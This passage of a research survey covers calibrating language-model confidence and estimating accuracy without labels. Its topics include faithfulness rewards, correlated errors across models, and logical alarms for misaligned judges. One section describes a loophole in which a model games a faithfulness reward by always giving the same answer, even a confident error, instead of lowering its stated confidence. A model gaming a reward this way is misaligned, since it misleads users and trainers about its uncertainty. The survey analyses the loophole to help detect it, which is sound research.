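Fine-tuning on probe scores raised accuracy on TriviaQA by about two to three points, apparently because training started from the base model. Starting from the reasoning model instead left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Ministral's by two points. When Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure on MMLU, the improvement in calibration carried over to the harder MMLU-Pro, where Qwen's ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.058. On competition math, the probe still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

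This kind of training can easily fail, as a smaller experiment shows. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The target confidence ranged from 5% when no answers were right to 95% when all ten were. Following his preregistered plan, he left out questions whose most common answer was wrong. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to state 95% almost every time, and its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

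Training on all 2,000 questions raised the AUROC to 0.77, but the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so both numbers were too extreme. Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points with either training set. On MMLU, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy there rose from 54% to 77%, perhaps because training changed the format of the model's answers.

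### Rewarding faithful confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward a model both for stating confidence that matches its consistency and for accurately assessing how well the two match.

For each training question, the model writes a group of answers and gives a confidence $c_i$ for every sentence. A program estimates the model's internal confidence $g_i$ in each sentence from the sentence's consistency with sampled answers. The program then gives each answer a faithfulness reward $f$, which is higher when the stated and internal values are close. Other rewards, which sum to $o$, cover correctness, factual calibration and format. The first two need labels.

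Next, the program calculates the share of the answer's $N$ sentences in which the two values differ by less than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$F_{\text{actual}} = \frac{\text{number of sentences with } |c_i - g_i| < \tau}{N}$$

The model predicts this share without seeing it. Its self-judgment score is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

Finally, the program compares each answer with the averages for its group, $\bar{o}$ and $\bar{f}$. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

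$$\text{advantage} = (o - \bar{o}) + \begin{cases} (f - \bar{f})(1 + Z) & \text{if } f > \bar{f} \\ f - \bar{f} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three of an answer's four sentences are within the tolerance, so the actual share is 0.75, and its faithfulness reward is 0.2 above average. If the model predicts 0.75, $Z$ is 1 and the answer gets 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 for faithfulness. If it predicts 0.25, $Z$ only falls to 0.75 and the answer gets 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35. A badly wrong self-judgment therefore reduces the reward only slightly, and much of the formula's effect may come from nearly doubling the weight on faithful answers.

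Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. They measured results with a revised cMFG that accounts for models whose internal confidence covers a narrow range. They also retested the two earlier label-free methods. The table gives averages over the ten datasets.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3 8B, faithfulness | Qwen3 8B, accuracy |
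|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The last two rows score stated numbers, and the two above them score wording. After another model turned the numbers into hedges in a second stage, the faithfulness scores were 0.82 and 0.83. For comparison, with *MetaFaith* prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

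Metacognitive feedback mattered most for how well the gain carried over to other datasets. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen's faithfulness rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA but fell to 0.20 on a set of questions about hallucination. With metacognitive feedback, it was at least 0.82 on every dataset. Llama's overall gain is less certain. Its original scores match those that *MetaFaith* reported on every dataset under the older cMFG, so part of the increase may come from the change of measure.

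Accuracy didn't fall, but for Qwen this depended on the choice of training questions. Liu and colleagues had each model rate how well its hedges matched its confidence, then trained it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. Training on randomly chosen questions instead reduced Qwen's accuracy to 23%. When they retested fine-tuning on hedged answers, Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%, so the small losses Eikema and colleagues found don't hold for every model.

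They also say that fine-tuning on hedged answers works mainly on tasks like the one used in training, but their Qwen results don't show this pattern. After training on PopQA, Qwen's faithfulness was 0.57 on that dataset and higher on eight of the nine others.

### Agreement first, then a few labels

A developer who can get some correctness labels may not need many. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) first teaches a model to express its confidence, then adjusts that confidence to match its accuracy. In the first stage, a program samples 20 of the model's answers to each of about 560,000 questions and calculates the share that agree with the model's most likely answer. A small set of added weights then learns to predict that share from the question alone. In the second stage, the same weights train on 1,000 questions with known answers to predict the share of the model's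 answers that are correct.

On the five datasets used in training, Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUROC of 0.71 with the first stage alone, about the same as sampling repeatedly, and 0.73 with training on the 1,000 labelled questions alone. Both stages together reached 0.84, compared with 0.86 for training on labels for all 560,000 questions. The two-stage method therefore used labels for 0.18% of the questions and achieved 98% of the AUROC from full labelling, or 95% of its improvement over chance.

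The labels did more than correct the level of confidence, because that correction alone wouldn't have changed the AUROC. The largest change came on a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.55 on these questions, barely better than chance, while the two-stage method reached 0.82. The model must have learned from the 1,000 labels which kinds of agreement are poor evidence that an answer is correct.

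On five other sets of factual questions, the AUROC was also 0.84. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice format differs from that of the training questions, the two-stage method did better than training on labels alone, even when that training used all 560,000 labels. The original weights stay frozen, so a developer can use the added weights only to estimate confidence and leave the model's answers unchanged. But the estimate comes from a separate output, and the model doesn't learn to put it into words.

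RLCR (Damani et al., 2025) instead combines a reward for right answers with a Brier penalty on stated confidence, so every training question needs a known answer. RLCR would push Gemma's stated confidence in "The Gangster" towards 0%, whereas a target based on agreement would push it towards 100%.

### Targets that go out of date

A hedge that matches a model's uncertainty before training may not match it afterwards. Suppose a model answers a question with "John Astin" 70% of the time and learns to call that answer "likely". If a later update raises the frequency to 95%, "likely" understates the model's confidence, and the old training data won't correct it. The fine-tuning that teaches the model to hedge can also cause this mismatch by changing how often the model gives each answer.

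One solution is to keep the answers fixed. Eikema and colleagues try to do this by keeping every sampled answer in its original proportion, and they report only a minimal shift in the distribution of answers after training. But Qwen lost 17 points of accuracy in the later retest, which means its answers changed a great deal. Many of its targets must therefore have been out of date by the end of training. Adding separate weights for confidence is safer, because the answers can then come from the original model.

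The other option is to recompute the targets as the model changes. Liu and colleagues do this by estimating internal confidence from the model's current samples throughout training. This takes more compute than fine-tuning on fixed data, and the recomputing ends when training does, so a later update can still leave the model with hedges that don't match its internal confidence.

The target scores may not have to describe the trained model exactly. Xi and colleagues took their scores from a reasoning model and used them to train its base model, and calibration still improved greatly.

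### When earlier training has narrowed the signal

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that post-training tends to push a model's stated confidence towards certainty. Teaching the model to report its internal confidence won't help much if that has also moved towards certainty.

The training signal in Cacioli's experiment was narrow. On 85% of the training questions, Gemma's ten answers were either all right or all wrong, which helps explain why the model learned to state only 5% or 95% confidence. Cacioli didn't test the base model, so the results don't show whether post-training caused the narrow signal.

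Hidden states may preserve information about uncertainty that the samples no longer show. A linear probe on the same Gemma model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.84, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.55. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* presents a method that reads the model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steers the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. However, learning to read accuracy from hidden states normally requires correctness labels. Developers with access to the base model may be able to use its probabilities as a reference that doesn't require labels.

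### Surface rules and empty consistency

A model could score well by learning which questions usually need a hedge. This shortcut is especially useful on PopQA, which Yona and colleagues list among the benchmarks that ask about very obscure subjects. A model that hedged on rare names would often be right, both on PopQA and on other trivia, so good results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA don't rule out the shortcut.

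Cacioli trained a second model on the same questions but shuffled the confidence targets among them. This model's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, so the first model's gain didn't come from learning the answer format. But shuffling also breaks any link between confidence and surface features such as rare names, so this control can't show whether the first model reads its internal state or follows a rule based on those features.

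Liu and colleagues offer stronger evidence from training on math problems instead of PopQA. Both models still reached about 0.80 on the ten datasets, and math problems could hardly have taught them to hedge on rare names. The models may have learned other surface rules, though. Xi and colleagues found that a simple classifier using features such as the length of the reasoning and the number of hesitations had an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.70 on other factual questions. Qwen's trained confidence did better, at 0.93 and 0.78, but these features carry some of the same information.

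Much of what the models learn seems to concern the question rather than the particular answer. Xi and colleagues' probe was much worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen. Averaging the probe's scores over each question generally made the trained models better calibrated. A model could learn this question-level confidence from a sense of what it knows or from the question's wording. Telling the two apart requires changing the model's internal state while keeping the question the same.

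Rewards for faithfulness have another loophole, because a model can earn them by changing its answers instead of its stated confidence. If it names John Astin in seven replies out of ten and states 95% confidence, the gap is 0.25. It could close that gap by lowering its confidence to 70%, but it could also close most of it by always giving the same name. The reward would be just as high if it settled on Ted Cassidy, and the model would then have replaced an uncertain answer with a confident error.

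Liu and colleagues' reward for correctness discourages this, but only on questions with labels. Without labels, a developer can still sample answers before and after training to check whether they have become more alike. More agreement isn't always bad, since the model may have become better at recalling the right answer. But if faithfulness rises while the variety of answers falls sharply, the rise isn't evidence that the model has become more candid.

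## What unlabelled data can and cannot show about accuracy

Without correctness labels, a developer can measure how often a model's answers agree with each other, how its probabilities compare with the base model's, and whether other models give the same answers. Estimating accuracy from these measurements requires an assumption about how models make mistakes, and the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

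### Two answer keys for the same answers

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and the developer records everything available without labels, including the answers, the probabilities, the hidden states and a thousand repeated samples of each reply. These records could be identical in two cases, one where the model gets 90 answers right and one where it gets 60 right. Any formula that estimates accuracy from the records alone would give the same number in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one. More samples or a better formula wouldn't help, because the records would still be the same in both cases.

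Many of these worlds are absurd, such as one in which a good model gets most simple sums wrong, but ruling them out takes knowledge from outside the records. That knowledge usually comes from earlier tests with labels, and using it assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, even with labelled data from one setting, a developer can determine a model's accuracy in another only by assuming enough about how the settings differ to fix how likely each answer is to be right. No method works for every kind of difference. In Moon's test, a score recalibrated on one set of trivia questions was unreliable even on another set of trivia questions.

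### Assuming that errors are independent

The oldest assumption is that graders make mistakes independently, meaning that among items with the same right answer, one grader's mistake gives no information about whether another grader is also wrong. Dawid and Skene used this assumption in 1979 to estimate how accurate doctors were when nobody knew the true diagnoses.

Suppose three graders answer yes or no with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their errors are independent. The right answer is "yes" for half the items, and each grader is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items. The first and third agree on 66%, and the second and third on 62%.

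Anyone can observe these three rates without labels. To work backwards, write $a_i$ for a grader's accuracy, $s_i = 2a_i - 1$ for its accuracy minus its error rate, and $g_{ij}$ for the rate at which two graders agree. Independence gives

$$2g_{ij} - 1 = s_i s_j$$

The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve the first grader and dividing by the third leaves only $s_1$:

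$$s_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8 \qquad a_1 = \frac{1 + 0.8}{2} = 0.9$$

The same steps recover 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends this to graders that are better at one kind of item than the other, and to tests where "yes" and "no" are not equally common. The method also requires most graders to do better than chance. Without that condition, accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would fit the agreement rates above equally well, because reversing the answer key changes each accuracy p to 1 − p but doesn't change how often the graders agree.

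Now suppose all three graders give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the items and behave as before on the rest. The first grader's true accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8% because the shared mistakes count as agreement. From these rates, the method estimates the first grader's accuracy at about 0.90.

The graders' answers would look the same if they had all been *right* on that tenth of the items, perhaps because those items were easy. The table compares the two cases.

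| Grader | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy if the shared answers are wrong | True accuracy if they are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Second | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The estimates are about right in the fortunate case and 9 to 11 points too high in the other. Grading more items makes the estimates more stable but does not bring them closer to 0.81. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) describes this error as occurring only with unlabelled data, since someone with labels can count each grader's mistakes.

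A fourth grader would help a little. Four graders have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so the rates may not fit any set of accuracies, which would show that the graders' errors aren't independent. But shared mistakes and shared easy items would produce the same misfit, so it wouldn't show which way to correct the estimate. Methods that estimate the shared error need a further assumption. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) assumes that a single common factor accounts for everything the judges' errors share, and warns that judges built on the same base model plausibly violate this assumption.

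The failure also occurs with real models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. This can't exceed the better model's error rate. But when they estimated error rates with Dawid and Skene's method, false agreement exceeded the better model's estimated error rate for 51 of 78 pairs on claims about film reviews, and for only 9 of 105 pairs on simple factual statements.

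An estimate that is too high can still help decide which model to trust. In the table, the method ranks the three graders correctly in both cases. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, used a version of Dawid and Skene's method to weight the answers of nine small language models to 1,560 questions. The weighted answers were right 76.9% of the time, 2.0 percentage points more than the best single model, and weights fitted on labels did not do significantly better. Rozza and colleagues point out that the reliabilities behind these weights needn't equal the models' true accuracies.

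A small labelled sample is the most direct check on the level of accuracy. If the first grader's accuracy is 0.81, it will get about 81 of 100 labelled items right, give or take 4, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 0.90. Twenty labels wouldn't be enough, because the margin would be about 9 points. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones and the scores of several classifiers. Its estimates of accuracy, ECE and similar measures had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labels alone. The labelled examples have to come from the same source as the rest, so this doesn't help with records that nobody is allowed to read.

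### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models often make the same mistake, so treating their errors as independent is not a reasonable approximation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, which had 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, which had 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

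Part of the excess over random picking may come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common, because question writers include wrong options that are meant to tempt people. This matters for explaining the mistakes, but the estimate above fails either way.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. If that trend has continued beyond the leaderboards Kim and colleagues studied, assuming that models' errors are independent becomes less reasonable as models improve.

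Using a strong model's answers in place of labels has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the strong model had made the same mistake.

Later studies found shared errors on other kinds of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A plain vote is the weakest label-free way of combining answers, and Rozza and colleagues' weighting beat their best model, so the paper's conclusion that no such method could close this gap is too strong. But no weighting can help on questions where nearly every model makes the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness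 of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six more.

Models also share errors when they estimate numbers without answer options that could mislead them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not noticeably more alike between models from the same family than between other models.

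*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation probably comes from the events themselves, because an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Repeated sampling can't expose confident errors, and asking a second company's model or rewording the question can also fail to reveal them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding drew 50 samples per question from many model set-ups on hard science and math questions, and found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found finance questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer to every variant of the question.

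Hamidieh's advice to compare models from different companies is still sensible, but it may achieve less than one would hope. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{false agreement} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, false agreement is 4% when their errors are independent and 8.8% when the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 only reduces false agreement to 7.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used probes to read models' judgments. For one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them.

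### Constraints between questions

Contradictions between a model's answers can reveal some errors without labels, even when the model gives the same answers every time it is asked. Gemma said that Matthau's first movie was "The Gangster". If it also said that he appeared in "The Kentuckian" and that "The Kentuckian" came out earlier, at least one of the three answers would have to be wrong.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses such contradictions to estimate the accuracy of classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories. Some categories exclude each other, so nothing can be both a city and an animal, and some contain others, so every cat is an animal. A program looks for the set of true categories and error rates that best fits the classifiers' outputs, these constraints, and a rule that a classifier's output is right unless it has made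 an error. On four datasets, the estimated accuracies were within a few percentage points of the true ones.

Only the constraints are certain, and they don't determine an error rate on their own. The method also assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, which fails when they share mistakes. Where the constraints don't rule out a fully reversed answer key, the program must also assume that most classifiers do better than chance. The accurate results therefore show that these assumptions suited the classifiers tested, but a group of language models with the same misconceptions could satisfy every constraint and still be wrong.

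Gorbett and colleagues counted only the agreement between models that is certain to be false. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims has made an error, and two models that accept both have made the same error. The share of pairs where two models make this shared error sets a minimum for false agreement, which they call the *consistency floor*.

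Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6% while the true rate is 10%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Those two answers are consistent with each other, so nobody can tell them from correct answers without knowing which number is larger.

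The share of false agreement that the floor captures depends on how the models fail. Gorbett and colleagues found that it captured 71% to 98% when they used the models' plain yes-or-no answers, but mainly because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. The share was 30% to 78% after they corrected for this tendency, and 5% to 77% for probes. A more consistent model contradicts itself less, so its floor can approach zero however often it is wrong. Training a model to be consistent would therefore make this check less informative.

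The floor is also provably the best possible minimum. Swapping which claim in a pair is true can turn agreement on a truth into a shared mistake without changing any answer. For the same reason, the only certain maximum for false agreement is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, whether or not it is true. The median maximum for plain answers was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while actual false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

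The guarantee depends on each pair having exactly one true claim. This is easy to arrange for numbers but much harder for a summary or a piece of advice, whose opposite may be unclear. If both claims in a pair are true, a model that accepts both is right, but the floor wrongly includes a shared error.

### Disagreement between training runs

Another approach estimates error from disagreement between models. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, 2021) trained two copies of a network on the same data, changing only the randomness in training. The share of unlabelled test items on which the two copies disagreed was close to each copy's error rate.

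It isn't obvious why these numbers should match, since two networks can agree on a mistake. The explanation lies in *calibration* across many training runs. Let $h_k$ be the share of runs that give answer $k$ to an item, and $r_k$ the chance that $k$ is right for items with that split. For two runs picked at random,

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 1 - \sum_k h_k^2 \qquad P(\text{one run is wrong}) = 1 - \sum_k h_k r_k$$

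If the shares are calibrated, so that answers given by 70% of runs are right 70% of the time, then $r_k = h_k$ and the two probabilities are equal.

Suppose that, for each photograph in a group, 70% of runs answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". Two randomly chosen runs will then disagree on 42% of the photographs on average. If 70% of the photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, a random run is also wrong on 42% on average. If only 40% show cats, the average error rises to 54%, but the disagreement is still 42%.

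Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this assumes what the method was supposed to check. Confirming that the runs are calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and those labels could be used to measure the error directly. They also found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, making the estimate least reliable on unfamiliar data, where people most want it.

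The result is still useful despite this objection, because it gives a definite condition under which disagreement tracks error, and there can be independent reasons to expect that condition to hold. The same arithmetic applies to repeated answers from one language model if we treat each sample as a run. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect calibration from a base model that answers trivia in a few words, so the rate at which two of its samples disagree is a sensible estimate of error. That reason doesn't apply to a post-trained model. For either kind of model, the estimated error is zero on a question that always gets the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

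### Minimum error rates and alarms

Some conclusions about accuracy hold regardless of how two graders' errors are related. If the graders disagree on 30% of items and each item has one right answer, at least one grader is wrong on every disputed item. Together they make at least 30 errors per 100 items, so their average error rate is at least 15%. The disagreement rate alone doesn't show how the errors are split, since one grader could be perfect and the other wrong 30% of the time.

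This minimum still holds when graders make the same mistakes, unlike the earlier estimate. With the shared wrong answers included, the first two graders disagree on 23.4% of items, so their average error is at least 11.7%. The true average is 23.5%. The independent-error method gives a more precise estimate of about 13%, but it is much too low.

The same reasoning applies to repeated answers. If ten replies about who voiced Gomez split 7, 2 and 1 among three names, at most seven can be right, so at least 30% are wrong. This holds only if the question has a single right answer. If a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* without saying which film, a split between Holloway and Johansson doesn't show that any reply is wrong, because each voiced the snake in a different film.

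Disagreement between graders sets a minimum on their average error but no useful maximum. Two yes-or-no graders that disagree on 30% of items could both be wrong on the other 70%, which would make their average error 85%. Disagreement can therefore justify a hedge but not a plain answer, because a plain answer requires the chance of error to be below a threshold such as 1/6.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds an alarm on this reasoning in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The user sets a requirement, for example that every grader must be right more than half the time on each type of item. For every possible number of items of each type in the answer key, a program checks whether all the graders could meet the requirement given their counts. If they could not in any of these cases, at least one grader fails it. The program makes no assumption about how the graders' errors are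 related.

Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) works through an example with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which a grader says which of two chatbot replies is better or calls a tie. A panel of the benchmark's authors preferred the first reply 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first reply 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. A grader can't correctly identify more ties than it called, so GPT-4 identified at most 3 correctly.

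Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these counts set off the alarm for any requirement above 46%. That threshold is too low, because the following answer key fits both graders' counts.

| Right verdict | Items | Panel right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply better | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second reply better | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

With this key, both graders are right on at least two thirds of the items of every type. The alarm should therefore go off only for requirements above two thirds. For both graders to exceed two thirds on every type, the key could contain at most 5 items of the first type, 14 of the second and 4 ties. That adds up to 23 items, but the test has 25.

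The correction makes the alarm less sensitive but doesn't affect the principle. It also shows that such an alarm can miss large failures. Judged by the votes of human experts, GPT-4 correctly identified only 14% of the ties, far below a requirement of 50%, but the counts alone can't prove that it fell short.

Comparing graders item by item can reveal more than comparing their totals. Two graders could each prefer the first reply on ten items and call the other ten ties, yet never agree on an item. An alarm that uses only totals would not go off, even though their average error is at least 50%. When an alarm does go off, it doesn't identify which grader is wrong. The problem may also be in the test, if some items have no single right answer.

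Adding graders makes disagreement more likely, but only if they don't all fail together. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) acknowledge that their earlier alarm detects nothing when every grader fails in the same way. If a second model also gave "The Gangster" as Matthau's first movie, the two models would agree completely, and the alarm wouldn't go off even if the required accuracy were 100%.

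## Testing uncertainty scores without correctness labels

Unlabelled data can't establish a model's accuracy, but it can show that an uncertainty score is defective. What counts as a defect depends on what the score should track. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, sort the tests in 159 papers by four targets:

- **Correctness:** whether the answer is right.
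- **Grounding:** whether a source in the prompt supports the answer, and whether the model actually relied on it.
- **Underspecification:** whether the question lacks a valid answer or has more than one reading.
- **Faithfulness:** whether two signals from the same model agree, such as its stated confidence and the consistency of its repeated answers.

Of these papers, 146 tested scores against correctness, 11 against grounding, 3 against underspecification and 6 against faithfulness. Faithfulness is the only target that needs no outside label, so a tester can measure it on any set of questions.

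Testing for grounding and underspecification requires labels, but not correctness labels. For example, anyone can check whether a filmography lists "The Gangster" first without knowing whether the filmography is accurate. Estimated error corresponds to correctness, and ambiguity corresponds to underspecification. Susceptibility has no corresponding target, but it overlaps with grounding because an answer that relies on a source should change when the source does.

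### Agreement between methods

Two measures of the same thing should rise and fall together, and each should agree less with measures of other things. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a procedure in which researchers measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

One method for measuring the three scores could be sampling. The tester would estimate error from disagreement between repeated answers, susceptibility from answers given after different contexts, and ambiguity from answers to clarified versions of the question. The other method could be asking the model how likely it is to be wrong, how easily it would change its answer, and how many readings the question has. The made-up correlations below show part of such a table.

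| | Error, sampled | Susceptibility, sampled | Ambiguity, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, stated | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Susceptibility, stated | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguity, stated | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists the usual criteria for reading the table. The correlation between two measures of the same trait should be the highest in its row, and it should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are not shown in this extract. Error and ambiguity meet the row criterion, but susceptibility doesn't. The model's statements about changing its answer correlate more strongly with sampled error (0.40) than with sampled susceptibility (0.30), so the question seems to measure general doubt. The other correlations needn't be zero, because doubtful answers really are easier to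 change.

Nobody appears to have filled in this table for the three scores, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applied the same procedure to personality questionnaires for language models.

The closest study of confidence is *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Ghosh, Kumar and Garg compared three ways of measuring it. The first asked the model for a number from 0 to 100, and the second asked for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on trivia and math. Before running the study, they predicted that the three measures would have rank correlations of at least 0.60 with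 one another.

The correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. They were low partly because 87% of the stated confidence numbers were 90 or higher and the last format allows only two responses. But the models also contradicted themselves. Under the points scheme, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

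Stated confidence was also nearly uncorrelated (0.09) with the scores from a probe on the models' hidden states. The probe agreed moderately well with repeated sampling, but this is weak evidence for either method because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probe to predict which questions would produce inconsistent samples.

Mixing easy and hard question sets can also create agreement between scores. When Ghosh and colleagues used labels to recalibrate the scores separately for each model and question set, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose to 0.83 across all the sets together. Most of that rise came from differences in difficulty between the sets. Any two scores that are lower on math than on trivia will correlate when the two kinds of question are mixed, so a tester should compute the table within one kind of question.

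When methods disagree, the table doesn't show which one is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues could find out because they had correctness labels. The next table covers 842 questions with all three signals. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly. *Resolution* measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level differs from the overall accuracy, so higher is better.

| Signal, after recalibration | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
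|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE mainly because it stays close to the models' overall accuracy. Agreement between samples has twice the resolution and the best Brier score.

Two methods can also disagree because each captures a different part of the same internal state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports such a case on multiple-choice questions. The hidden state just before the answer predicted both stated confidence and a calibrated confidence measure, and once that state was known, neither measure helped predict the other. But the state separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

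### Rewording and changes of meaning

Confidence in an answer shouldn't depend on wording, but it should usually differ between answers with different meanings. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures of this that need no correctness labels. *Robustness* is one minus the standard deviation of the confidence in an answer across reworded instructions. *Stability* is the same calculation across answers with the same meaning. *Sensitivity* compares the confidence gaps between answers with different meanings with the gaps between equivalent ones.

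Suppose a method gives 0.8 to "John Astin", 0.7 to "It was John Astin" and 0.3 to "Ted Cassidy". The standard deviation of the first two is 0.05, so stability is 0.95. The gaps between the Astin answers and the Cassidy answer average 0.45. The gaps among the Astin answers average 0.05, counting each answer's zero gap with itself. Sensitivity is the difference between these two averages, 0.40.

Xia and colleagues showed what these measures add to the usual ones by simulating a method that uses each question's true difficulty but ignores the answer. The method had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would look good in most papers, but its sensitivity was 0. Such a method can help a user decide which questions to worry about, but it can't help them choose between two answers to the same question.

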